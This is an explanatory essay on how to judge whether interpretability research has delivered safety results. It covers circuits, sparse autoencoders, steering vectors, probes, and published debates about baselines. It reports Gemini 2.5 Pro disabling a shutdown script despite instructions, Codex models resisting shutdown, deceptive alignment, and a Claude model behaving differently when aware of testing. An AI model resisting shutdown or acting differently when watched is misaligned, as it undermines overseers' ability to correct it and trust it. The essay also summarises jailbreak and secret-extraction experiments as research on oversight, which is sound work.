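# What should count as a delivered safety result from interpretability research

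## The two research traditions and the five tests

Interpretability is research that explains or analyses an AI model by studying its internal states and computations. The field exists because developers do not write those computations by hand. They design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and they often cannot explain the behaviour they observe in the finished model. Researchers justify much of this work on safety grounds, because someone who could follow how a model reaches its answers might catch deception, or a dangerous ability, that tests of its behaviour miss. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that working out how models operate seems "of overriding importance".

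Whether the research has made any model safer is a separate question, and people who know the same experiments disagree about it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies assume understanding leads to safer systems and that this assumption is largely untested. They also list the definition of a successful result as an open question, and the lack of an agreed definition explains much of the disagreement. A reader who asks whether a method beats a well-written prompt can accept every number in a paper and still reach the opposite verdict from a reader who asks whether the method revealed something true about neural networks. Five tests of this kind recur, and researchers have argued in print for several of them.

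### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, and these lists are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same from one input to the next. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. Leaving out some rescaling, the activations after layer $\ell$ for an input $x$ are

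$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the tokens, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of a block that moves information between tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a block that transforms each token's list separately. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can examine what any single block contributed or add a term of their own.

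A feature is a direction in the activations that appears to stand for a concept. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons, the individual numbers in the activations, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for vastly more than $n$ directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, though only $n$ can be exactly so. Both ideas, that concepts lie along directions and that these directions outnumber neurons, remain hypotheses, and Barez and colleagues list several representations that no single direction captures.

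A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares the result with a threshold. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Steering vectors address that gap, because researchers add them to the activations, or subtract them, and watch whether behaviour changes. The simplest recipe takes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. Three prompts that tell the model to answer honestly produce (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), and three that tell it to lie produce (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3). Then

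$$\mu_{\text{honest}} = (4, 2), \qquad \mu_{\text{lying}} = (1, 3), \qquad v = \mu_{\text{honest}} - \mu_{\text{lying}} = (3, -1)$$

Suppose a new prompt produces $h = (1, 1)$. Multiplying $h$ by $v$ entry by entry and summing gives $3 - 1 = 2$. The honest average scores 10 and the lying average 0, so with a threshold halfway between them, at 5, the new prompt falls on the lying side. This uses $v$ as a probe, but the same vector can also be used for control. Adding it gives $h + v = (4, 0)$, which scores 12 and falls on the honest side. In practice, researchers multiply $v$ by a coefficient that sets how far it shifts $h$. A researcher can instead remove the part of $h$ that lies along $v$, which leaves $(0.4, 1.2)$ and a score of 0. Every input treated this way scores 0, so the direction no longer separates honest prompts from lying ones.

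Probes and steering vectors both need a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary itself. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Their SAE approximates an activation $x$ by

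$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which it is active (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the rewritten activation close to the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active entry in proportion to its strength. With $\lambda$ at zero, the SAE could reconstruct well by switching on thousands of entries, but the result would be no easier to read than the raw activations. With $\lambda$ very large, it would switch on nothing. Between these extremes, training favours using an entry only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. At $\lambda = 5$, the value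 in the Claude experiment, an entry of length 1 and strength 0.4 adds 2 to the penalty, so training favours leaving it off if it would reduce the squared error by only 1.5. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every strength and lengthening every entry to match.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any one token. Some entries matched specific concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to deception or to security flaws in code. But the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The team also warned against reading much into the existence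 of a deception entry, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one car-detecting neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 takes input from window features in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features in the lower part. In language models, the parts may be attention blocks, attention heads, or dictionary entries like those of an SAE. Most current methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced a single token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace.

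### The circuits programme

In March 2020, Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay that compared their approach to looking through a microscope. Most interpretability work at the time sought a simple explanation of a whole network, but they proposed to spend thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the connections between them. They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They called all three claims speculative and cited as a precedent three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

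Their evidence came from vision models and was most thorough for neurons that detect curves. They gave seven arguments that these neurons do what they appear to do. Synthetic images of curves activate them, rotating an image shifts the activity to the neighbouring detector, and later neurons that respond to circles and spirals take input from them. In the most demanding check, they set all the weights by hand, following the proposed explanation, and the handmade version behaved much like the trained one. For the third claim, Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence from a couple of simple features that appeared in several vision models.

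The essay makes no promise about safety, but the safety researcher Evan Hubinger had already described the promised benefits in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which gives his interpretation of Olah's thinking after long exchanges between them. It lists four benefits in order of importance. The first is auditing, in which developers inspect a model before deployment and, if it has learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. To practise, Olah's team had one researcher secretly modify a network and another diagnose the change from the network's internals, without looking at its errors. The remaining benefits are designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer, and using models as "microscopes", which means extracting their knowledge without letting them act. The auditing argument applies only if the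 model is not actively trying to deceive the tools, so it excludes the case that worries many safety researchers most.

Olah moved to Anthropic, and the programme moved to language models. In an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) set a more ambitious long-term goal for safety, which was to establish claims such as "a model will never lie". He wrote that ordinary testing cannot establish such claims because it measures average performance on familiar inputs. He suggested that a complete list of a model's features might let researchers enumerate them and so cover everything the model could do. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. SAEs are the programme's main attempt to obtain such a list.

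### Representation engineering

The rival tradition got its name in October 2023 from a paper led from the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a top-down method in which researchers choose a concept that matters, such as honesty, find the matching direction in the activations, then read it or change it. Zou, Phan and colleagues borrowed the contrast between the two traditions from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between neurons and another through patterns of activity across populations of neurons.

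Reading takes three steps. The researcher writes prompts that bring out the concept, for instance by asking how much truthfulness a statement contains, then collects the activations, by default at the last token, and uses a linear method to extract a direction from them. The difference of averages in the example above is one such method, but Zou and colleagues mostly paired prompts, took the differences between their activations, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. For control, they added or subtracted the vector, projected it out, or pushed each activation further toward whichever side it was already on. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), uses the same division into reading and control.

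One of their experiments concerns jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. From 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, they extracted a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The direction distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, even after they appended a nonsensical string of characters that made the model comply with most harmful requests. When they amplified activity along that direction with the string in place, refusals of harmful requests rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests that the model followed fell from 98% to 92%.

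Circuit researchers hoped to understand networks well enough to make them safer one day, while Zou and colleagues wrote that representation engineering could already address many aspects of that goal. In an appendix on existential risk, they claimed progress on deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to behave well until it is powerful enough to stop. Their reason was that they could influence whether a model lies. That is weak support for the claim, since a model that lies because a prompt told it to may not resemble one that conceals its own aims. They also acknowledged that their work might lead people to worry less about deceptive alignment and developers to race harder.

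In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe bottom-up work as taking a network's components and looking for their roles, and top-down work as taking roles and looking for the components. Olah objects to top-down work on the grounds that whoever searches for a concept will probably find something correlated with it. For example, someone probing for dog heads will find a "dog head detector" in a layer that contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together those predict a dog's head very well. Zou and colleagues argue against bottom-up work on the grounds that complex systems have properties that no inventory of small parts reveals. They cite experiments in which networks kept working after researchers removed entire layers, a result that a purely circuit-based account has trouble explaining.

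Neither complaint rules out useful results, and how much each one matters depends on the purpose. A probe that misdescribes what a layer computes may still work well as an alarm, and an incomplete set of circuits may still contain true explanations. The two traditions are also hard to separate cleanly. Researchers can steer a model with a feature found with an SAE, and newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable sentences, don't fit well in either tradition.

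### Five tests of a delivered result

| Test | Question | Who would naturally ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | On the same task and at comparable cost, does the method beat the best competing method that does without interpretability? | An engineer choosing a tool |
| Deployment | Does the method run in a product that people use, where its output affects what the product does? | The operator of the product |
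| Audit | Did the method find something, or change a conclusion or a decision, when investigators examined a model before its release? | An auditor |
| Safety case | Would the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use be weaker without the interpretability evidence? | A regulator |
| Knowledge | Did the work establish something true about neural networks that holds beyond the cases studied, useful or not? | A scientist |

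The jailbreak experiment shows how much the answers can differ. An engineer would notice that Zou and colleagues compared their steered models only with one another and with the untouched model. They didn't test a filter that reads the prompt or a model with extra refusal training, so the experiment leaves the baseline question open. Elsewhere in the paper, they did compare their truthfulness direction with a competing method, a prompt that asks the model to rate how true an answer is. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For the largest model, the direction scored between 66% and 70%, depending on the examples used to extract it, and the prompt scored 59%. For the middle-sized model, the direction scored between 50% and 54%, and the prompt scored 50%. The standard way of scoring the benchmark gave 30% for the largest model and 36% for the middle-sized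 one, so the direction would have looked far better than it was if they had reported only that comparison.

The operator of a chatbot would look first at ordinary traffic. With no jailbreak present, the same intervention reduced the share of harmless requests that Vicuna followed from 94% to 88%, while refusals of harmful ones stayed at 99%. A company might well decide against using it. This test also covers factors that accuracy figures omit, such as running costs and delay, so a method could be slightly less accurate than a baseline and still be worth using in a product.

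An auditor would care more about the reading than the steering, because an audit needs a signal that survives when the model's behaviour has gone wrong. But the researchers knew which concept they were looking for, and an auditor with an unreleased model often does not. The audit test also requires a real release, so finding a flaw that a colleague planted counts only as practice.

A regulator looks in a safety case for claims about every situation the stated use covers. An 83% refusal rate on harmful requests under one known attack does not support such a claim, and neither would 99%, without some reason to expect the rate to hold against untried attacks. Interpretability could in principle provide that reason by showing why the model refuses. Olah's "a model will never lie" would pass this test if anyone could establish it.

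The experiment is scientifically interesting whether or not the steering succeeds. The nonsense string could plausibly work by hiding the harmfulness of the request from the model, or the model could register the harm and comply anyway. The probe's accuracy favours the second explanation, but one model and two kinds of jailbreak are too few to show how general it is. In 2020, Olah and colleagues complained that their field tended to ask whether a method is useful and neglected whether it yields true statements. They wanted to hold claims about circuits to the standard of natural science, under which anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

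## Arguments about how interpretability should be judged

Most proposals for judging interpretability respond to complaints that safety researchers published in 2023. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued most bluntly that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He doubted that even a complete list of a model's features would help an auditor. A feature that responds to guns does not make a model dangerous, and the properties that worried him, such as skill at hacking, belong to the whole model. He also thought that interpretability tended to come after other methods had already made the discovery. For example, researchers tracked language models' loss (a measure of prediction error), tested the models on random tokens, and found that they abruptly learn to copy repeated sequences during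 training. Looking inside the models added only that this change coincides with the appearance of "induction heads", attention heads that search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, held a written debate about bottom-up work, which is what they meant by "mechanistic". The participants agreed that it was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. They disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation has to cover. To measure this, researchers replace part of a model with whatever the explanation predicts that part will do, and see how much of the performance survives:

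$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when the part always outputs its average, and $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss when the explanation replaces the part. The best example one participant could offer was an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, that makes the model less likely to copy earlier words. The explanation covered 77% of the head's contribution, and a more specific version covered 30–40%.

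Sceptics wanted explanations of large models to score about 99%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that guessing words from their frequency alone gives a loss of 7.0, a strong model gets 2.0, and its weaker predecessor gets 2.1. Measured against the frequency baseline, the predecessor would score (7.0 − 2.1)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 98% as an "explanation" of the strong model. An explanation that scores 90% might therefore cover nothing beyond what the older model could already do, and everything dangerous about the new one could be in the missing 10%. The other side replied that the gap between two such models probably comes from a few crucial places where the stronger one gets the answer right, and that 99% may be unattainable anyway if models are collections of simple heuristics that interact in messy ways.

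In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticised bottom-up research and favoured top-down work, the approach taken in *Representation Engineering*, which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote. But Segerie's complaint also applies to top-down methods. He was unsure whether steering vectors counted as interpretability at all, or whether they achieved much that prompt engineering could not.

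Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to six sceptical claims. He answered the claim that neural networks are too complicated to understand by arguing that people built them and that biologists persist in studying harder systems. He answered the claim that the research improves nothing with a list of examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus built a better image classifier using a new method for tracing a classifier's outputs, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better state-space models, a competing design to the transformer. Some of his defence depends on a broad definition of interpretability, which includes the informal study of attention across machine learning. Under that definition, nearly all improvements to neural networks would count as benefits of interpretability.

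On safety, Potts largely agreed with the sceptics. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or set of activations responsible for it. Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story, and that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. He was writing in August 2025, a month before Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later writers often cite as such a success.

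### Proxy tasks and the simplest method

By December 2025, a prominent bottom-up team at Google DeepMind had accepted much of the sceptics' case. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They thanked Ryan Greenblatt, among others, for making many of the same points earlier.

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a problem whose solution would help the arrival of AGI go well. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Researchers can rarely work on a North Star directly because the models that matter most do not exist yet, so they choose a proxy task with a measurable result on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would change their minds about the larger problem.

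In one project the team supervised, the North Star was to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as hints that the model is in training. The proxy task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, the researchers succeeded by deleting the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning.

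Google DeepMind's team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. It had measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given level of sparsity, and the numbers improved. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the researchers could not tell what any other value implied about what SAEs could do. They learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing. Their most contentious conclusion was that ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged, like other interpretability work, by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". They do not want such work to stop, and they say they would welcome a very complex method if it verifiably worked.

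The other half of the proposal is method minimalism, which means trying the simplest method first and adding complexity only when it fails. The team's main example involves no interpretability tools in the usual sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, with a warning that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looks a lot like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found what seemed to be confusion about which of two instructions took priority. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then complied every time, so they did not go on to examine its internals.

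That is a good argument for reading the transcript before training an SAE, but a weaker one for reading being enough. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, and because those models are closed, the DeepMind team could only guess at the reason. The method also worked because the written reasoning pointed to the right hypothesis, which would not happen with a model that hid its motives.

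How much of the proposal a reader can accept depends on which of its assumptions they share. The team labels the goal and the time horizon as premises. The other rows in the table come from the team's replies to objections.

| Premise | What follows for someone who rejects it |
|---|---|
| The main goal is for AGI to go well | North Stars matter less. A scientist who only wants to understand networks should still check each insight against an objective task. |
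| The work should pay off within about ten years | The urgency goes. The team thinks that frequent feedback speeds up longer projects too. |
| The first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models | Today's proxy tasks lose much of their value, and so does nearly all other experimental safety research. Basic science looks better, though it is hard to know which findings will carry over. |
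| Too few interpretability researchers already work this way | The call for others to switch loses its force. The advice on how to run a project still stands. |

The team admits that it finds the last of these hard to judge. It also says that someone could reject both the goal and the time horizon and still run many of the same experiments. Its argument depends more on a general belief that research projects with feedback make faster progress per unit of effort than projects without it. The evidence for this is the team's own experience, above all with SAEs. The belief seems plausible, but the team's regret about one metric does not show that every long-term project needs a short-term task.

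### Actionability

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the field wants practical results, it should judge research partly by them, because researchers respond to what their field rewards. Interpretability has no agreed measure of success like the benchmarks used in the rest of machine learning. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Even if the field didn't want practical results for their own sake, they would still be useful as a test, because a finding that works when someone acts on it is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis that produced it.

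As evidence of the problem, they report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability drew criticism from at least one reviewer for being insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret without one for other venues, although researchers who submit to such a workshop presumably try harder than most to make their work actionable.

Their definition requires that the work produce insights about a model and that those insights guide decisions that serve some purpose outside interpretability. They count only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. This last condition is stricter than it looks because it requires knowing what a developer would have done without the research, and papers rarely include that comparison.

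Orgad and colleagues then grade work on concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, meaning how much evidence there is that the action achieves something useful. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's MLP blocks act as a memory, in which "keys" match patterns in the text and the corresponding "values" supply information. Their paper recommended no action, so it scores low on both dimensions. A year later, Meng and colleagues drew on that idea to build ROME, a method for editing individual facts in a model. Orgad and colleagues score ROME high on both. Other researchers propose verifying scientific models by examining their internals, so that scientists can trust the predictions. These proposals score high on concreteness but low on validation because they don't test whether the action helps. Orgad and colleagues give no example of a vague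 action with strong evidence behind it, presumably because it is hard to test an action that nobody has specified.

ROME shows that a method can earn the top grade for concreteness and still damage the model. To find where a model stores a fact, ROME adds noise to the encoding of the prompt, which makes the model lose the answer, and then restores the original output of one MLP block at a time. It edits the block that does most to recover the answer, and a small change to that block's weights makes the model produce a different answer. But Barez and colleagues report that ROME and other early methods substantially damaged the edited models' general abilities, a problem that newer methods have largely reduced. Such damage counts against a method under another of Orgad and colleagues' criteria, specificity, which requires an intervention to leave unrelated behaviour alone.

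Orgad and colleagues' sharpest criticism is of "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Suppose one steering method makes a model refuse 70% of harmful requests and an older one manages 60%. A paper can report a ten-point improvement, but if a carefully written prompt gets 85%, neither method improves on what the developer could already do. Orgad and colleagues want methods judged by their gain over simpler ones that require no deep understanding of the model. Steering with SAEs, for instance, would have to compete against targeted prompting and against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights.

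They apply this comparison mainly to methods that change a model's output. An explanation meant to help doctors decide whether to trust a diagnosis is judged by whether they decide better or faster with it. Research meant for regulators is judged by whether it makes audits or other rules feasible at a reasonable cost. Actionability is therefore broader than the baseline test, which it includes, and some of the work it covers would fit better under the audit or safety-case tests.

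Actionability also covers much that has nothing to do with safety. Orgad and colleagues credit induction heads with influencing Mamba, a state-space model, which is a success by their standard. Google DeepMind's team would count it only if it helped AGI go well, and some safety researchers regard such gains as a drawback because they make models more capable without making them safer. A delivered safety result therefore has to lead to an action that reduces some risk, which actionability alone does not require.

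### What a contest can miss

Both proposals reward measurable success, so they are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing something like "I should lie now". The detector would score well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that lies strategically. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own results, test them on different kinds of data, and change the proxy task when it no longer tracks the North Star.

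This is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain how researchers would know when a proxy has stopped working. They can only check for failures they think of, and the North Star usually concerns future models that nobody can test yet. One reader of the post gave the example of extracting secrets from current models by writing the opening words of the answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. A more capable model might recognize the trick. The reader wanted more experiments on models deliberately trained to have the awareness that future systems will probably have. The team is wary of such constructed models because their quirks may not appear in real ones, and one team member replied that a good proxy in a real model is preferable when one exists. Orgad and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by requiring that findings carry over to other models and settings. This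 would catch a method that exploits one benchmark's peculiarities, but not one that fails only on systems that don't exist yet.

A different worry is that contests with baselines select against understanding. An interpretability project has to pay for access to the model's internals, specialised tools and slow analysis, whereas someone writing a prompt pays for none of that. If projects survive only by beating the prompt, the survivors will be the ones that moved the number, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The two can come apart in either direction. A steering vector may suppress a behaviour for reasons that nobody understands, and a correct account of a circuit may lose to a well-phrased instruction. (Some researchers go further and defend curiosity, or the pursuit of complete understanding, without asking for any near-term use.)

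Google DeepMind's team answers that a proxy task can test understanding itself. In another project it supervised, researchers compared ordinary base models with versions trained to reason at length. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack and mainly needed to learn when to do so. To test this, the researchers let the base model write, used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It didn't need to beat a competing product, because it was built to test a prediction. The team concludes more generally that someone proposing a method must compare it with baselines, while someone proposing an explanation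 mostly needs to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

That concession is real but limited, because the team also thinks that explanations count as safety contributions only if they themselves bear on safety, and that few insights into today's models do. In its view, most of what interpretability currently contributes to safety is methods, which must be compared with baselines.

Orgad and colleagues reply that they want the field to track actionability, not require it of every paper. They call exploratory work like that of Geva and colleagues "imperative". But they also argue that researchers follow incentives, and they want reviewers to reward actionable work more. If they are right about incentives, some people will drop exploratory projects even if reviewing guidelines call such work valuable. One participant in the debate that Greenblatt and colleagues published had a more practical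 answer, borrowed from economics. The field could adopt a kind of industrial policy, subsidising promising methods while they are still uncompetitive, on the understanding that they must eventually be compared with the alternatives. It is hard to decide how long the subsidy should last, and a critic and a defender of SAEs would probably disagree about it.

### Whether understanding makes models safer

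In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They conclude that the question is still open and disputed, though they credit the field with real progress in extracting features, finding circuits and changing behaviour in targeted ways. They recommend treating interpretability as one of several layers of protection. They think a proper answer would have to establish whether a task such as detecting deception could be done just as well without looking inside the model.

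Barez and colleagues also describe how partial understanding of a model could make things worse. A team might search for a circuit responsible for deception, cover 30% of the model's computations and find nothing. If the team then reports that the model has no such circuit, people may trust the model more than they did before the search, even though the circuit could be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of the model they analyzed and to limit their claims to that part. They are also concerned about how much compute this research needs. Training cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that help researchers trace circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. Barez and colleagues argue that before funders make such large investments, they should estimate how much the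 same resources would improve safety if used elsewhere.

The survey is more optimistic in one place, where it says that mechanistic analysis will probably remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. That prediction is hard to reconcile with an assumption that it calls largely untested. The reasonable reading is that researchers have shown that a model's internals can reveal things its behaviour does not, but have rarely shown that developers ended up with a safer model as a result. The calls for stricter evaluation in Barez and colleagues and in Orgad and colleagues are also not independent, since Fazl Barez, Naomi Saphra and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers.

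### Three rules for assigning credit

People who agree on a standard for success can still disagree about whose result met it. When an experiment succeeds, the credit could go to the technique it used, to the earlier research that made it possible, or to the people who ran it. These options often lead to the same answer, but they lead to different ones for the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic researchers used a steering vector to make the model less aware that it was being tested, and misbehaviour appeared that the ordinary tests had missed.

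If credit follows the technique, the result belongs to the top-down tradition. The most effective tool was a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much like the recipe in *Representation Engineering*, and SAEs did no better. But this depends on counting steering as interpretability. Google DeepMind's team reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. It classes the Sonnet case as "model internals" instead, because the researchers used the vector mainly for control. The team says that its own broader approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability either, and that the label doesn't matter. The label doesn't matter for choosing a tool, but it matters a great deal when someone cites the Sonnet result as proof that mechanistic interpretability has delivered.

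The answer is more mixed if earlier research also gets credit. Work on contrastive steering has the most direct claim. It rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, which both traditions share, so neither can claim sole credit for it. A rule for crediting earlier work needs a limit, or it would also credit the inventors of the transformer. One option is to count earlier work only if the result would have been much less likely without it, which resembles the condition that Orgad and colleagues place on decisions. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so the answer will usually be a matter of judgement. Without some rule for crediting earlier work, exploratory research like the 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues could never earn credit for what others later built on it.

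If credit depends on who produced a result, the bottom-up tradition has a strong claim. Jack Lindsey's team of five did the work, and Lindsey had previously helped develop Anthropic's circuit-tracing methods. The DeepMind team thinks mechanistic interpretability researchers were the right people for the project because they had learned how to work with model internals. That may well be true, and it is a fair reason to hire them, but judging research by who did it is too generous. This rule would also credit interpretability with the shutdown experiment on Gemini, in which an interpretability team read some text and edited a prompt.

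The technique rule is the most useful for judging a claim that interpretability made a particular model safer, because an outsider can check it against the published method. The other two rules are better for deciding which research to fund and whom to employ. Anyone counting successes needs to state their rule first. Otherwise, the Sonnet result can be credited to the top-down tradition because it used a vector, or to the bottom-up tradition because of who did the work.

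## Controlled comparisons with simpler methods

A fair version of the baseline test gives both sides their best method and the same budget. Write $W$ for the methods that use a model's internals, $B$ for those that do without them, and $S(m)$ for the score of a method $m$ on some task. At a budget $c$, the marginal value of the internals is

$$M(c) = \max_{m \in W,\ \text{cost}(m) \le c} S(m) \;-\; \max_{m \in B,\ \text{cost}(m) \le c} S(m)$$

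It is negative whenever the best prompt or fine-tuned model outperforms the interpretability method. Fine-tuning belongs in $B$ because people can fine-tune a model's weights without examining them.

Developers can also use both kinds of method together. If $C$ contains every method in $W$ and $B$, along with every combination of them, the added value in combination is

$$A(c) = \max_{m \in C,\ \text{cost}(m) \le c} S(m) \;-\; \max_{m \in B,\ \text{cost}(m) \le c} S(m)$$

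This can't fall below zero as long as the developer picks the best option, because $C$ includes everything in $B$.

Suppose a black-box monitor (a language model that reads conversations) catches 80% of harmful conversations and a probe catches 60%. If the probe replaces the monitor, its marginal value is −20 percentage points. The developer could instead use both and flag a conversation when either method raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, the probe catches 60% of the 20% that the monitor missed, which brings the total to 80 + 12 = 92%. If the probe catches only conversations that the monitor already caught, the total stays at 80%. The individual scores are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell whether to add the probe from a paper that reports only those scores.

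If each method wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the two together may flag up to 2%. A fair comparison would therefore test the monitor alone at the same false-alarm rate as the pair. With that looser threshold, the monitor might catch 85% by itself, which would cut the probe's contribution from 12 points to 7.

### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on the same concepts, using two layers each of Google DeepMind's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. (Christopher Potts, one of the team, later wrote the reply to sceptics discussed above.) For each layer, the team took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini helped produce 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

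In the detection task, a method scores passages for the presence of a concept. Its performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept gets a higher score than a random passage without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the steering task, the method pushes the model to bring in the concept while answering ordinary instructions. A language model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. An answer with a zero on any criterion gets zero overall, so a method gets no credit for bringing in the concept if the answer is irrelevant or incoherent.

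| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model rates the passage, or writes an instruction to place before the user's | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns small edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning through a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained for both tasks at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
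| Difference of averages | Average activations with the concept minus those without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The dictionary entry whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | The direction along which differences between paired activations vary most | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | A classifier trained on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

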